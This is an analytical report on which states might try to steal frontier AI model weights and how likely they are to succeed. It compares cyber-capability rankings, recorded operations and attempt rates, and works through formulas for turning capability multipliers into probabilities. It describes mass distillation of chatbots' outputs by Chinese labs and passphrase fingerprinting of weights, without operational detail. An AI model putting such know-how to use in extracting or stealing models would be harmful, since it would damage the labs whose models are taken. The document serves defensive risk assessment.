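Speed is also a doubtful guide to skill in espionage. CrowdStrike could time only the intrusions it detected, and a spy may wait on purpose. Russia was the quickest country in CrowdStrike's data, but in the successful SolarWinds operation, which the US government blamed on Russia's foreign intelligence service, the malicious code lay dormant for up to two weeks before contacting its operators.

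Speed helps a thief most when defenders notice the break-in and the thief has to finish before they react. Copying out terabytes of model weights may take far longer than moving between machines, so a thief who moves between machines 16 times faster would not be 16 times more likely to succeed.

### Staff and budgets

The gap looks much smaller when measured by headcount. Packet Storm's *US Army report says many North Korean hackers operate from abroad* gives the Army's estimate that Bureau 121, North Korea's main hacking organisation, has at least 6,000 members. US Cyber Command, the American military's hacking and network defence force, said in 2018 that its 133 teams had about 6,200 people.

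But the two numbers cover different things. Bureau 121 also handles electronic warfare, such as jamming radio signals. The American figure leaves out the National Security Agency (NSA), the CIA and the contractors who work for both, and it includes many people who defend military networks. A headcount also counts the author of a new exploit the same as a beginner who sends fake job offers.

Estimates of how many hackers China has are often very large, but people quote them without saying what they compare. Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, told Congress in 2024 that China's hackers would outnumber the FBI's cyber staff by at least 50 to 1, even if all those staff worked only on China. That ratio compares a country's attackers with one agency's investigators, not with another country's hackers.

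Budgets are even harder to find. The 2013 *Washington Post* report on 231 American cyber operations, which RAND cites, also described a $652 million American programme for breaking into foreign networks. China, Russia and North Korea publish no comparable figures. Budgets are also hard to compare. An American agency may pay a contractor several times what a North Korean programmer costs, so spending ten times as much would buy it less than ten times the working hours. But comparing spending would understate the advantage of an agency that can reuse the tools and access it has paid for over decades.

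### Operations country by country

**China** has the longest public record of breaking into technology companies. In January 2010, Google announced that attackers from China had stolen some of its intellectual property and targeted at least 20 other large companies in the same campaign. In 2023, Chinese hackers read email at more than 20 organisations using a stolen Microsoft signing key, a piece of secret data used to verify users' identities.

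Charrier and colleagues describe a 2025 campaign in which operators linked to China targeted technology companies' own intellectual property, possibly including source code. The thieves could search a vendor's source code for new flaws in its products and use those flaws to attack its customers. Success at one company can therefore make later operations against others easier, which is one reason a lead in capability might last.

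John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, told Cybersecurity Dive that China draws on industry and universities as well as government to develop zero-days. China's Ministry of State Security also tries to recruit engineers. In 2021, an American jury convicted one of its officers, Yanjun Xu, of trying to steal aviation trade secrets, partly by cultivating an employee of GE Aviation. That attempt failed, but successful recruitments rarely reach a court.

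More recent accounts mostly describe patient operations. Recorded Future (2026), a threat intelligence company, reports that Salt Typhoon, a China-linked group it calls RedMike, built up access to telecommunications networks selectively and held it quietly. *The Cyber Gap* (Ferren, Segal and Doshi, September 2026) argues that the United States has neither the defences nor the deterrent to deal with China's hacking apparatus. Because this is partly a judgement about American weakness, it suggests that China would have a high chance of success against many American targets, but it is weaker evidence of how China would do against an unusually well-defended one.

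**Russia** has fewer famous operations against technology companies, but some were exceptional. In 2020, investigators found that its foreign intelligence service had hidden code in an update from SolarWinds, an American software company. Up to 18,000 customers installed the update, and the intruders chose a much smaller number of them to exploit. They also viewed some of Microsoft's source code.

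The same service broke into Microsoft again in late 2023 by guessing the password of an old test account. It read senior employees' email and later accessed some source code. On RAND's scale, the SolarWinds operation looks like at least OC4, but an OC1 amateur could guess a password. A count of Russian zero-days would not include the second break-in.

Russia can also draw on criminals. Voo and colleagues left the state's ties to ransomware gangs out of their scoring, so Russia is not among the few countries they scored for making money. Charrier and colleagues mention one Russian group that has carried out both financial crime and espionage and used two zero-days in 2024. Counting such groups as part of the state could considerably change an analyst's estimate of Russia's attempt rate.

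The gap between the rankings and the record of operations is widest for **North Korea**. In 2021, IISS wrote that the country lacked the capability for sustained or sophisticated operations. Five years later, Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, called its cyber programme "sophisticated and agile" and said it had probably stolen $2 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025 alone (*DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to HPSCI*, 2026).

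It may have improved, or IISS may have underrated it from the start. Stealing cryptocurrency takes some of the same skills as stealing a model, such as deceiving employees and moving through a company's systems. But a model thief also has to get terabytes of data out of those systems, while a cryptocurrency thief can move a large sum with only a short secret key.

American prosecutors have also described schemes in which North Korean programmers used borrowed or stolen identities to get remote jobs at more than 300 US companies. RAND's experts gave attackers below OC4 the lowest possible score for placing an agent inside a company, so North Korea routinely does something they thought only a strong state could do. Most of these workers seem to want the salary, and a remote programmer at an ordinary company has nothing like the access of the few people at a lab who can reach its weights. Still,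 the method gives North Korea a route into companies that its position in the rankings would not suggest.

**Iran** has relied more on persistence than on new techniques. In 2018, American prosecutors charged nine Iranians with stealing more than 30 terabytes of data from universities and other organisations, largely by tricking professors into giving up their passwords. A large AI model is much smaller than that. But the thieves collected the data over several years from hundreds of institutions with weak security, so the case is poor evidence that Iran could copy a similar amount from one alert company.

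Iran's present capability is particularly uncertain. In March 2026, Gabbard described the Iranian regime as intact but largely degraded by American and Israeli attacks, though she was speaking mainly of its leadership and military. Iran's cyber units may have suffered less than its missile forces, since hackers need little equipment and can work from elsewhere, or they may have lost people who are hard to replace.

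**The United States and its allies** appear least often in Western records, although nearly every expert ranks them near the top. IISS judged that American offensive capability was probably the most developed in the world, but its full potential was "largely undemonstrated". The best public evidence comes from leaks and foreign companies. In 2015, Kaspersky, a Russian security company, described hackers it called the Equation Group, whom many researchers link to the NSA. The group had been active since at least 2001 and could hide its code in the built-in software of hard drives.

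Among US allies, IISS credits the United Kingdom with world-class strengths in cyber intelligence, centred on its signals intelligence agency, GCHQ. Breaking Defense reports that IISS also considered a shortage of skilled staff a handicap. Israel ranks far higher for intelligence than for overall cyber power. These countries share intelligence with the United States to varying degrees, so their individual scores may understate what each could do with US help.

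Belfer ranks Saudi Arabia, a US ally, 26th of 30 countries for intelligence capability, but a state with few skilled hackers can still get information by recruiting the right employee. In 2022, an American jury convicted a former Twitter employee of acting as an agent of Saudi Arabia, which had wanted information on the government's critics.

### Who gets caught and named

These records contain only operations that someone discovered, traced to a country and made public. If a state carries out N operations and a fraction v of them are recorded, its recorded count is N × v. The ratio of two states' recorded counts is therefore the true ratio of their operations multiplied by the ratio of their values of v.

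Suppose State X uses 40 zero-days in a year and researchers trace a quarter of them to it, while State Y uses 30 and researchers trace a tenth. The public count is 10 to 3, so X looks more than three times as active as Y, although it used only a third more zero-days. The public count would be the same if Y had used 100 zero-days and researchers had traced 3% of them, but Y would then have been two and a half times as active as X.

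Better hackers are probably harder to detect, so this error doesn't cancel out. A state's count could even fall as its hackers improve. China's total fell from 12 zero-days in 2023 to five in 2024 and then doubled, and an analyst can't tell from the counts alone whether its groups were less active in 2024 or just more careful. Charrier and colleagues think their figure of 14 zero-days in edge devices is probably too low because such devices are hard to monitor. Chinese groups favour those devices, so China's count may also be too low.

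The number of attacks a company records also depends on where the victims are. Google and CrowdStrike are American companies with many Western customers, and they see attacks on those customers best. In an interview with Naicker, Virpratap Vikram Singh, a researcher at IISS, said that Western states and their allies increasingly report incidents, and that they use public attribution to build alliances. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, found that more states named alleged attackers in 2025. A rise in the number of operations blamed on China or Russia may therefore partly reflect a change in diplomacy.

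Combining sources doesn't necessarily help, because an analyst who merges several lists can easily count one operation twice. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, started a public database of state-sponsored incidents because the existing information was confusing. It pointed out that the hackers who broke into the Democratic National Committee went by at least eight names, including Fancy Bear and Sofacy. Voo and colleagues use the Council's database for their index, so agreement between the index and the incident record is not independent confirmation.

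Official assessments can use secret evidence, so they should depend less on what companies happen to see. Gabbard told Congress that China and Russia were the most persistent and active cyber threats to the United States. But persistence and activity reflect how often a country attacks at least as much as how skilled it is, and her statement has no numbers that would separate the two. The National Interest's *What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong* (2026) argues that the assessment behind her statement understates the cyber risk. American agencies also have no reason to rate their own country in a list of threats.

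### How far the measures disagree

The table sets the main measures side by side. A dash means that the measure gives no figure for that country.

| Measure | United States | China | Russia | Israel | Iran | North Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belfer 2022, overall rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 19 | 10 | 14 |
| Belfer 2022, intelligence rank | 1 | 2 | 10 | 6 | 18 | 25 |
| Belfer 2022, intelligence rank on capability alone | 1 | 2 | 8 | 5 | 25 | 29 |
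| Belfer 2022, commercial gain rank | 2 | 1 | 3 | 17 | 10 | 21 |
| IISS 2021, tier | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Google, zero-days attributed in 2024 | 0 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Google, zero-days attributed in 2025 | – | At least 10 | At least 1 | – | – | 0 |
| CrowdStrike, average breakout time in 2018 | – | 4 h | 19 min | – | 5 h 9 min | 2 h 20 min |
| Reported cyber staff | 6,200 | – | – | – | – | 6,000 |

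China ranks 27 places above North Korea on Belfer's measure of intelligence capability and one tier above it in IISS's assessment. But the two were tied on zero-days in 2024, and North Korea was 1.7 times as fast as China in 2018. With China as the reference state, an analyst could use this evidence to defend a capability multiplier for North Korea anywhere from almost 0 to more than 1.

The ranking is more certain for some other pairs of countries. China and Russia each rank above Iran on every measure in the table that covers the pair. The size of Russia's lead over Iran is unclear, because CrowdStrike's eight-year-old measure of speed is the only one that gives a finite ratio.

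An analyst assessing a particular lab can do better by choosing evidence that matches the likely route of attack. If the lab's weakest point is its edge devices, the equipment that connects it to the internet, China's record of compromising such devices is the most relevant. If the lab hires many remote contractors, North Korea's record of getting people hired deserves more weight than its rank in any index. None of the measures covers the last step, getting terabytes of weights out of a guarded network without being stopped, so the analyst has to rely on judgement there.

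## Which states would try, and how hard?

Records of past operations reflect both how skilled a state's hackers are and how often their government uses them. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion article from 2025, cites a CrowdStrike finding that China-related hacking rose by 150% in 2024. Chinese hackers probably tried more often, or CrowdStrike caught more of them, since they almost certainly did not become two and a half times as skilled in one year. An analyst who used a single multiplier for all these factors would have to record the rise as a jump in China's capability.

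### Keeping intent separate from skill

Suppose the reference state mounts two serious operations a year against a lab, each with a 10% chance of success. Its hazard rate is 2 × 0.1, or 0.2 per year. State C is half as likely to succeed per operation and mounts one every two years, so its hazard rate is 0.5 × 0.05, or 0.025 per year. Lower skill divides the rate by two and less effort divides it by four, so State C's rate is an eighth of the reference state's.

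If an analyst treats the figure of one eighth from a record of past thefts as State C's capability, then multiplies it by a quarter to allow for State C's lack of interest, the result is 1/32. That is four times too low, because the record already reflects the lack of interest. The same mistake is easy to make with RAND's feasibility scores and the full Belfer scores, which also include some measure of willingness.

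Now suppose State C's government decides that it needs the model and starts trying to steal it twice a year. Its hazard rate rises to 0.1 within weeks. An analyst who treats the one eighth as a measure of skill will leave it unchanged, because skill takes years to build. Another analyst might notice the extra thefts, conclude that State C's hackers have become four times as good, and then overestimate State C's chances against targets it has always tried hard to reach, such as a rival's defence ministry.

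The two quantities are separate but not independent, since a state that expects to fail has less reason to try. In the simplest model, a state mounts an operation if

pV > C + qD

Here p is the chance of success, V is what the model is worth to the state, C is the cost of the operation, q is the chance of being caught, and D is the damage that would follow. Better defences lower p, so they can also reduce how often states try.

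Even if a state doesn't fear being caught, the model has to be worth a lot to justify the operation. An OC4 operation that costs the full $10 million and succeeds 5% of the time makes sense only if the model is worth more than $200 million to the state. For a $1 billion OC5 operation with a 40% chance of success, the threshold is $2.5 billion. These thresholds are probably too high, because RAND's budgets are upper limits and a state can use its access to a lab for other purposes. Still, few states would probably mount a top-priority operation for a model they could soon match by other means.

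### Released and unreleased models

A state's incentive to steal a model depends less on how far its own models trail the leading ones than on how far the best model it can freely download does. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* reports that GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model, could match Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at working as an agent. Russia or Iran can download and run such a model instead of stealing one.

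Estimates of the gap between the leading American and Chinese models vary. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, put it at six to nine months, while Stanford's AI Index suggests that Chinese models have largely caught up in quality. Just Security puts the average gap since 2023 at about seven months. Axios reports that some people doubt that good benchmark results mean China can compete at the frontier.

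Dave Banerjee argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that most stolen models would be worth little because this gap is small. The post is undated, and its author calls it hastily written. Banerjee thinks a thief who sold access to a released model would probably lose money, because the original developer has more chips and could undercut the thief. The weights would reveal little about how the lab trained the model. Other states might pay $100 million or more for a copy, but Banerjee doubts they would if open models were only a couple of months behind. A thief could still remove the safeguards and use the model for surveillance or weapons research.

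Banerjee makes an exception for unreleased models that speed up AI research, and gives the example of a future model that makes its developer's research five times as fast. A state that stole it and got the full benefit for six months would do 30 months of research in that time, a gain of two years. With a model that sped up research by only 10%, the state would gain about 18 days over the same period. An analyst therefore can't assign a state one attempt rate for all of a lab's models, because the state might ignore most of them and use its best team to steal one.

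The Cipher Brief also describes unreleased models as the most important to protect, but gives more reasons. The article argues that China could use them to find zero-days, write malware that is harder to detect and strengthen its armed forces. Chinese developers could also distil a stolen model into smaller, cheaper ones, which would get around some of the limits that American chip export controls impose. The article recommends that the US government tell labs which foreign operations are targeting them and treat AI as critical infrastructure.

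The military argument for theft is weak when the lab is about to release the model, because China could wait a few weeks and use it through proxy accounts. It is much stronger if the lab holds the model back or offers it only to approved customers. In 2026, according to Axios, the Trump administration was debating how to release Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of safety and national security concerns. Such delays keep dangerous capabilities away from the public, but they also extend the period in which theft is the only way to get them.

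### Who could run a stolen model

A state that steals a model needs chips to run it, and the number depends on how it uses the model. At RAND's 2024 estimate of half a cent per thousand tokens, a thousand intelligence officers each using a million tokens a day would cost about $1.8 million a year, which almost any state could afford. Running 100,000 copies as AI researchers, each using 10 million tokens a day, would cost about $1.8 billion a year. The newest models may cost more to run than those RAND considered, and a country under sanctions may be unable to buy the chips at any price.

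Just Security cites an October 2025 estimate from the US Federal Reserve that the United States had about 74% of the world's high-end AI computing power and China 14%. China could therefore run a stolen model for its spies, its army and a substantial research programme, though it could probably run fewer copies than the lab it stole from. Russia, North Korea and Iran could use a stolen model for hacking or intelligence analysis but would be very unlikely to catch up in AI by using it.

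For a state that trains its own models, research secrets may be a better target than the model itself. "Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" reports that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Eight months of a lab's secrets could therefore help China as much as doubling its chips. The same secrets would be nearly useless to North Korea, which has no large training runs to improve.

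AI trade secrets are easier to steal than model weights. In early 2026, an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and trade secret theft involving AI technology, according to an Axios report reposted by Currier (2026). Some of China's operations against AI labs are probably meant to steal secrets like these, so counting them all as attempts to steal weights would overstate the attempt rate.

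### What distillation says about demand

In the September 2026 advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI say that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The agencies describe distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy and say that it makes development significantly faster and cheaper, though they don't say by how much. They give the example of Moonshot, which they say used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3 model.

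The companies get around American firms' regional restrictions partly through a grey market of resellers known as "transfer stations". The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) covers Anthropic's own accusations, against one more lab than the agencies name. When the White House made a similar accusation in April, the Chinese embassy in Washington called it "pure slander", as PC Gamer reports.

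CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from an American think tank, gives a better idea of the scale. Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges with Claude by DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, which the AI researcher Nathan Lambert estimates at 150 to 400 billion tokens. The set of worked examples that DeepSeek's R1 model learned to imitate contained about 6.4 billion. Split evenly, each company's haul would be 8 to 21 times that size. (CNAS says it would be larger by "orders of magnitude", which overstates its own figures.)

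All this could mean that China badly wants American capabilities. The companies paid for thousands of accounts and adapted quickly when American firms blocked them. When a new Claude model was released, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. If the Chinese government knew about this and did nothing, it presumably has no objection in principle to taking American technology, and it might be willing to take the weights too.

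Distillation may instead make theft less necessary. It needs no break-in, and an accused company can deny it and continue. CNAS points out that distillation also uses American chips to generate the training data, which leaves Chinese developers' own chips free for other work. A stolen model, by contrast, would have to run on Chinese chips from the start.

Both readings can be right, but for different models. Distillation is a good substitute for stealing a model that anyone can subscribe to, but it can't copy a model that only the lab's employees use. The advisory is therefore a reason to lower estimates of how often China tries to steal released models, and perhaps to raise them for unreleased ones. Neither adjustment should be large, because the advisory is about companies, and a government that knows about their distillation has not necessarily ordered its spies to steal weights.

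The adjustment could also change if American labs get better at stopping distillation. The agencies advise them to subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect a distiller, to make the data less useful. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House official behind the April accusation, doubted that capabilities gained by distillation would last. If they fade, or if the accounts stop working, theft becomes more attractive. No one knows by how much, because no one knows how much distillation has helped. CNAS explains that a proper test would mean spending hundreds of millions of dollars to train the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data.

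### The price of being caught

A state that steals a leading American model risks sanctions, retaliation and the loss of its access to the lab. Banerjee suggests that an attacker might have only "one chance", because labs would tighten security after a theft, but also says that security is hard enough that there may be many.

A state that steals a model can lower its risk of being caught by keeping the model to itself. Banerjee describes how a lab could train a model to respond in a particular way to a secret passphrase. If a suspicious copy later appeared online, the lab could enter the passphrase to check whether the model was its own. The lab couldn't run this test on a copy that a state used only on its own closed networks, so stealing a model for military use or research is safer than stealing one to sell.

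States also differ in how much they could lose if they were caught stealing a model. China trades heavily with the United States, so it has more to lose than North Korea and Iran, which are already under severe sanctions. The risk of being punished may be falling for all states. Lee (2026) argues in *Dark models* that AI is making Chinese cyberattacks harder to detect and punish.

### How the states compare

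**China** has the strongest reasons to try. It has enough chips to benefit from a stolen model, and its lag in AI is short enough that one theft could close it. Defense One (2026) reports that American intelligence agencies consider China the United States' "most capable competitor" in AI. CrowdStrike (2026) attributes to groups linked to China more than 58% of state-sponsored targeted intrusions against technology companies in the year to March 2026. That figure covers the whole technology sector, not only AI companies. The report says only that AI is "likely" a high-value target for these groups, but in promoting it, CrowdStrike says that they spy on technology companies to steal AI capabilities they can't build fast enough.

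Chinese hackers also have many targets besides AI models. In August 2025, CISA and its partners warned of a sustained campaign to gain long-term access to critical infrastructure networks around the world. A year later the NSA (2026) joined a warning about QTFY, a Chinese group that targets military networks and infrastructure.

RAND's figure of more than 100 OC4 operations a year for a top cyber power gives a rough way to turn these priorities into an attempt rate. If China runs 100 a year, with a fifth of them against technology companies and a tenth of those against four leading AI labs, each lab faces one attempt every two years on average. If half go to technology companies and 40% of those to the four labs, each lab faces five attempts a year. Both sets of shares are guesses, and no public evidence rules out either.

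**Russia** has less to gain. Banerjee notes that it lacks the chips to compete with American companies in selling access to a model, and the same shortage would limit how much it could use a stolen model for research. Its intelligence services are also busy elsewhere. ThreatCluster's *2026 Intelligence Assessment Highlights Cyber Threats from Adversaries*, a brief second-hand summary, mentions ongoing Russian cyber campaigns against NATO. Russia might still want a model that is unusually good at hacking, and exposure would harm it less than it would harm China because its relations with the United States are already so bad. One attempt on a given lab every one to ten years seems plausible.

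**North Korea** mainly wants money. CrowdStrike thinks revenue is the main aim of Famous Chollima, a North Korean group responsible for 47% of the state-sponsored operations against technology companies in which people typed commands by hand. This figure can't be compared with the 58% for China, which covers a different set of operations. If a stolen model sold for Banerjee's $100 million, it would bring in a twentieth of the $2 billion that North Korea probably stole in cryptocurrency in 2025, and a buyer would be harder to find.

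North Korea could also hardly afford a large operation. RAND cites a 2015 estimate that the country spends $400 million to $800 million a year on cyber operations, less than the maximum budget of one OC5 operation. The most likely attempt is an opportunistic one, in which a North Korean programmer hired under a false name turns out to have useful access. This could happen without the government ordering anyone to target AI labs, so the attempt rate is especially hard to guess.

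**Iran** probably tries least. It has few chips, and after this year's attacks its intelligence services have more urgent concerns. It may also be able to get AI from an ally. The America First Policy Institute's *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* says that in April 2026 Iran attacked American forces with weapons that used Chinese AI built on stolen US technology. The institute is an advocacy group that wants a tougher policy on China, but if the claim is true, Iran benefited from American AI without stealing it itself.

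The table shows how these differences in effort would affect the risk of theft if all four states were equally skilled, with a 5% chance of success per operation. The attempt rates are judgements based on the reasons above.

| State | Serious attempts a year at one leading US lab | Chance of theft within a year |
|---|---|---|
| China | 0.5 to 5 | 2.5% to 23% |
| Russia | 0.1 to 1 | 0.5% to 5% |
| North Korea | 0.05 to 1 | 0.25% to 5% |
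| Iran | 0.01 to 0.2 | 0.05% to 1% |

Using the geometric mean of each range, China tries about 35 times as often as Iran. If the lab were easy to break into, few estimates of skill would produce that large a gap between two states' chances of success. If the security reviews that Faisal describes are right about OpenAI and Anthropic, several states may already be skilled enough to steal from them, and the risk depends mostly on which ones try.

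**The United States** would be the state most able to steal a Chinese model, but it has little reason to. American labs are ahead by most accounts, and anyone can download many of the best Chinese models. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios that China might have much better models that it keeps private. American intelligence agencies would want to know whether it does, but they could find out from test results or internal emails, without copying terabytes of weights. They would have a better reason to take the weights of a Chinese military model, which they could study for weaknesses. Few American operations of any kind become public, and none against a Chinese AI lab appears to have done so.

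### A lab's own government

All these estimates concern foreign states. RAND's warning about a lab's own government applies to countries whose intelligence services have a history of domestic cyber or physical operations. RAND doesn't list such countries, but most people would include China and Russia.

A domestic intelligence service can do things that a foreign one can't, such as order a telecoms company to cooperate, send officers into a data centre or threaten an employee's career. Seizing the whole site is also far easier for a government whose soldiers are already in the country. Such a government's chance of success may be close to 100%. If so, the chance of theft is the chance that the government wants the model and the lab won't hand it over, and ranking states by hacking skill wouldn't improve the estimate.

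An analyst also has to decide what counts as permission. Most people would not call it theft if a lab obeys a court order to give the government a copy of a model, but a secret copy made by the domestic intelligence service clearly is theft, even though the government ends up with the same files. Official requests may make secret copying unnecessary, so a government with strong legal powers might rarely attempt theft and still have every model it wants.

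A similar problem arises when a lab keeps its weights in a data centre in another country. The Cipher Brief mentions a proposed American export rule that would have required companies to secure models they store or train overseas. The host government controls the police, the power supply and the work permits of the data centre's staff. A host state with very few skilled hackers could therefore have a better chance of copying the model than Russia does.

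## How can a difference in capability be turned into a probability?

The comparison of attempt rates used the same 5% chance of success per operation for every state. To drop that assumption, an analyst needs a capability multiplier and a rule for applying it. Suppose the reference state has a 30% chance of stealing a lab's model within a year, and an analyst judges a second state to be "four times as capable". The second state's chance would be 63%, 76% or an impossible 120%, depending on what the analyst multiplies by four.

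### Three ways to multiply by four

In the formulas below, P is the reference state's chance of theft, k is the multiplier and Q is the second state's chance.

The simplest rule is to multiply the probability:

Q = k × P

Multiplying a 30% chance of theft by four gives 120%, but a probability can't exceed 100%. Capping the result at 100% doesn't help much, because it would make the theft certain, which "four times as capable" doesn't imply.

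Multiplying the odds avoids the problem. The reference state's odds are 0.3 / 0.7, or about 0.43. Four times that is 1.71, and odds of 1.71 correspond to a probability of 1.71 / 2.71, or 63%. In one formula:

Q = kP / (1 − P + kP)

The result can never reach 100%, however large k is. Guidance from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, uses an algebraically identical formula for human error. Analysts start with a basic probability that a plant operator makes a mistake, then multiply it by factors for conditions such as stress or poor training. They use the formula when several bad conditions could push the product above 100%.

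However, an analyst should not switch to that formula only when plain multiplication gives a result above 100%. With a multiplier of four, raising the reference state's probability from 24% to 26% would then lower the second state's from 96% to 58%, so a more capable reference state would make the second state look much less capable.

The third option is to multiply the hazard rate, which takes a few more steps:

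1. Divide the year into n short slices. If the hazard rate is h per year, the chance of a theft in any one slice is about h/n, and the chance of no theft is about 1 − h/n.
2. The model stays safe all year only if every slice passes without a theft. The chance of that is (1 − h/n)^n, which gets closer and closer to e^(−h) as the slices get shorter.
3. So 1 − P = e^(−h), which means that h = −ln(1 − P). For the reference state, h = −ln(0.7), or about 0.357 per year.
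4. The second state's hazard rate is k times as high: 4 × 0.357 = 1.427. Its chance of failing all year is e^(−kh), which is the same as (e^(−h))^k, or (1 − P)^k.

This gives the formula

Q = 1 − (1 − P)^k

and the second state's chance is 1 − 0.7⁴ = 1 − 0.24, or 76%. The second state is like four copies of the reference state working independently, and the lab keeps its model only if all four fail.

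Medical researchers use this formula to work out how many patients a treatment would save. In an example from *Practical methods for incorporating summary time-to-event data into meta-analysis*, 58% of bladder cancer patients survive two years with the standard treatment. A new treatment that multiplies the hazard rate by 0.85 raises that share to 0.58^0.85, or 63%.

### When the choice matters

The three rules give nearly the same answer when theft is unlikely:

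| Reference state's chance | Multiplier | Multiplying the probability | Multiplying the odds | Multiplying the hazard rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4 | 120% | 63% | 76% |
| 1% | 4 | 4.0% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| 30% | 1/4 | 7.5% | 9.7% | 8.5% |

As long as both states' chances stay below about 10%, the three answers differ by less than a tenth, far less than the uncertainty in any capability multiplier. An analyst who thinks a lab is well defended can therefore use whichever rule is easiest. The choice matters when either state has a substantial chance of success. For a reference state at 30%, an odds multiplier of 4 has the same effect as a hazard multiplier of 2.8.

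Multiplying the odds always gives the answer closest to the reference state's own chance, whether the second state is stronger or weaker. It therefore makes states look more alike than multiplying hazard rates does.

The rule matters just as much when an analyst works backwards from two probabilities to a multiplier. *Relative Measures of Association for Binary Outcomes* uses a trial in which 51% of people with a fever took a malaria test without a subsidy and 73.8% did with one. The subsidy multiplied the probability by 1.45 but the odds by 2.7. By the formula above, the equivalent hazard multiplier would be 1.9. Multiplying the original probability by 2.7 would give an impossible testing rate of 138%.

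Hazard multipliers are also easy to misread as multipliers on probability. *How hazard ratios can mislead and why it matters in practice* gives the example of a cancer therapy that halves the hazard rate, which people wrongly describe as cutting the risk of recurrence or death by 50%. If the reference state had a 60% chance of stealing the model, a state with half its hazard rate would have a 37% chance, not 30%.

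### What each rule assumes

The best rule depends on why the second state is more capable. It may have more teams, better teams or a method that the reference state lacks, and each changes the chance of theft differently.

Multiplying the hazard rate is appropriate when a state makes more independent attempts than the reference state, or completes them faster, with the same chance of success each time. For example, a state with four teams, each as good as the reference state's one team, has four times the hazard rate if it sends all four against the lab and they don't all fail for the same reason. If the attempt rate already includes the extra teams, including them in the capability multiplier as well would count them twice.

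Multiplying the odds of success is a suitable way to model a difference in skill, because extra skill helps most when success is uncertain and adds little when success is almost certain anyway. For example, multiplying the odds by four raises a 50% chance to 80%, but a 99% chance only to 99.75%.

But skill affects individual operations, and the 30% is a chance for a whole year. Suppose the second state's better hackers have four times the reference state's odds of success in each operation, and both states run the same number of operations. The reference state's yearly chance is 30% in every row of this table:

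| Operations a year | Reference state's chance per operation | Second state's chance per operation | Second state's chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 63% | 63% |
| 2 | 16% | 44% | 68% |
| 4 | 8.5% | 27% | 72% |
| 10 | 3.5% | 13% | 74% |

With a single operation, the result is the same as multiplying the yearly odds by four. With many operations, each has a small chance of success, so multiplying its odds by four is almost the same as multiplying its probability by four, and the result approaches the 76% found by multiplying the hazard rate. The two rules are therefore less different than they look, and the true figure for a more skilled state probably lies between their results.

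An analyst who has separate estimates of the attempt rate and the success chance can reasonably apply skill to the odds of one operation and effort to the hazard rate. In the earlier example, the reference state ran two operations a year, each with a 10% chance of success, which gave it a hazard rate of 0.2 and an 18% chance of theft within a year. A state with four times the odds per operation succeeds 31% of the time, so with the same effort its hazard rate is 0.62 and its yearly chance is 46%. If it tries half as often, its yearly chance falls to 26%.

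Multiplying the probability doesn't correspond to any realistic difference between states. It is only an approximation for rare events.

Huitfeldt (2022), in *Mindel C. Sheps*, describes a further weakness of multiplying probabilities. The answer depends on whether the analyst counts successes or failures. If the chance of theft starts at 30%, "four times as capable" could reasonably mean that the state is four times as likely to steal the model, which gives 120%. It could also reasonably mean that the lab is a quarter as likely to keep the model safe, which gives a 70% / 4 = 17.5% chance of safety and an 82.5% chance of theft. Applying the factor of four to the odds gives a 63% chance of theft either way.

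Huitfeldt discusses a solution that Mindel Sheps, a Canadian physician and biostatistician, published in 1958. Sheps argued that researchers should measure the effect of something harmful on the people who would otherwise have escaped harm. Smoking, for example, can only kill people who would have survived without it. The same reasoning helps with a state that has all of the reference state's abilities plus one more.

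Suppose the second state's extra ability is a well-placed insider, who would succeed in 40% of the years in which the reference state's methods fail. If the reference state has a 30% chance of stealing the model, the lab keeps it from the second state with a probability of 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, so the second state's chance is 58%. Against a lab where the reference state has only a 1% chance, the second state's chance is still 41%, because the insider doesn't need to get past the defences that stop everyone else. No single multiplier fits both labs. A multiplier on probabilities would have to be about 2 for the first lab and 41 for the second.

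Real insiders face some of the same defences as hackers, so their effect on the probability of theft usually falls somewhere between a multiplier and a separate addition. *Shall we count the living or the dead?* (2021) defends this kind of simple model, even though it rarely describes reality perfectly, because it helps people reason about why a new case might differ. An analyst who has recorded that a state has an extra route knows what to change when a lab closes that route, but would have to guess if they had recorded only "four times".

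### Longer periods

If the hazard rate stays constant, the reference state's chance of theft within three years is 1 − 0.7³, or 66%. The second state's is 1 − 0.7¹², or 99%. The multiplier of four applies whether the period is one year or three, because the hazard rate is also multiplied by the length of the period.

With an odds multiplier, by contrast, the result depends on the period it is applied to. Multiplying the reference state's three-year odds by four gives a probability of 88%. Multiplying its odds for each year by four, and then combining the three years, gives 95%. An analyst who uses an odds multiplier therefore has to specify the period.

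The figures of 66% and 99% are probably too high for most labs, because a constant hazard rate assumes that an attacker who has failed for two years is as likely to succeed in the third as in the first. Jonsson and Olovsson (1997), in *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior*, used data from intrusion experiments to propose that attacks go through three phases. In the first, attackers learn about the system and rarely succeed. In the second, they try standard methods and succeed much more often, at intervals that fit a constant rate. In the third, they have run out of standard methods and must invent new ones, so success becomes rare again. Applying the rate from the second phase to all three years would therefore overestimate the risk.

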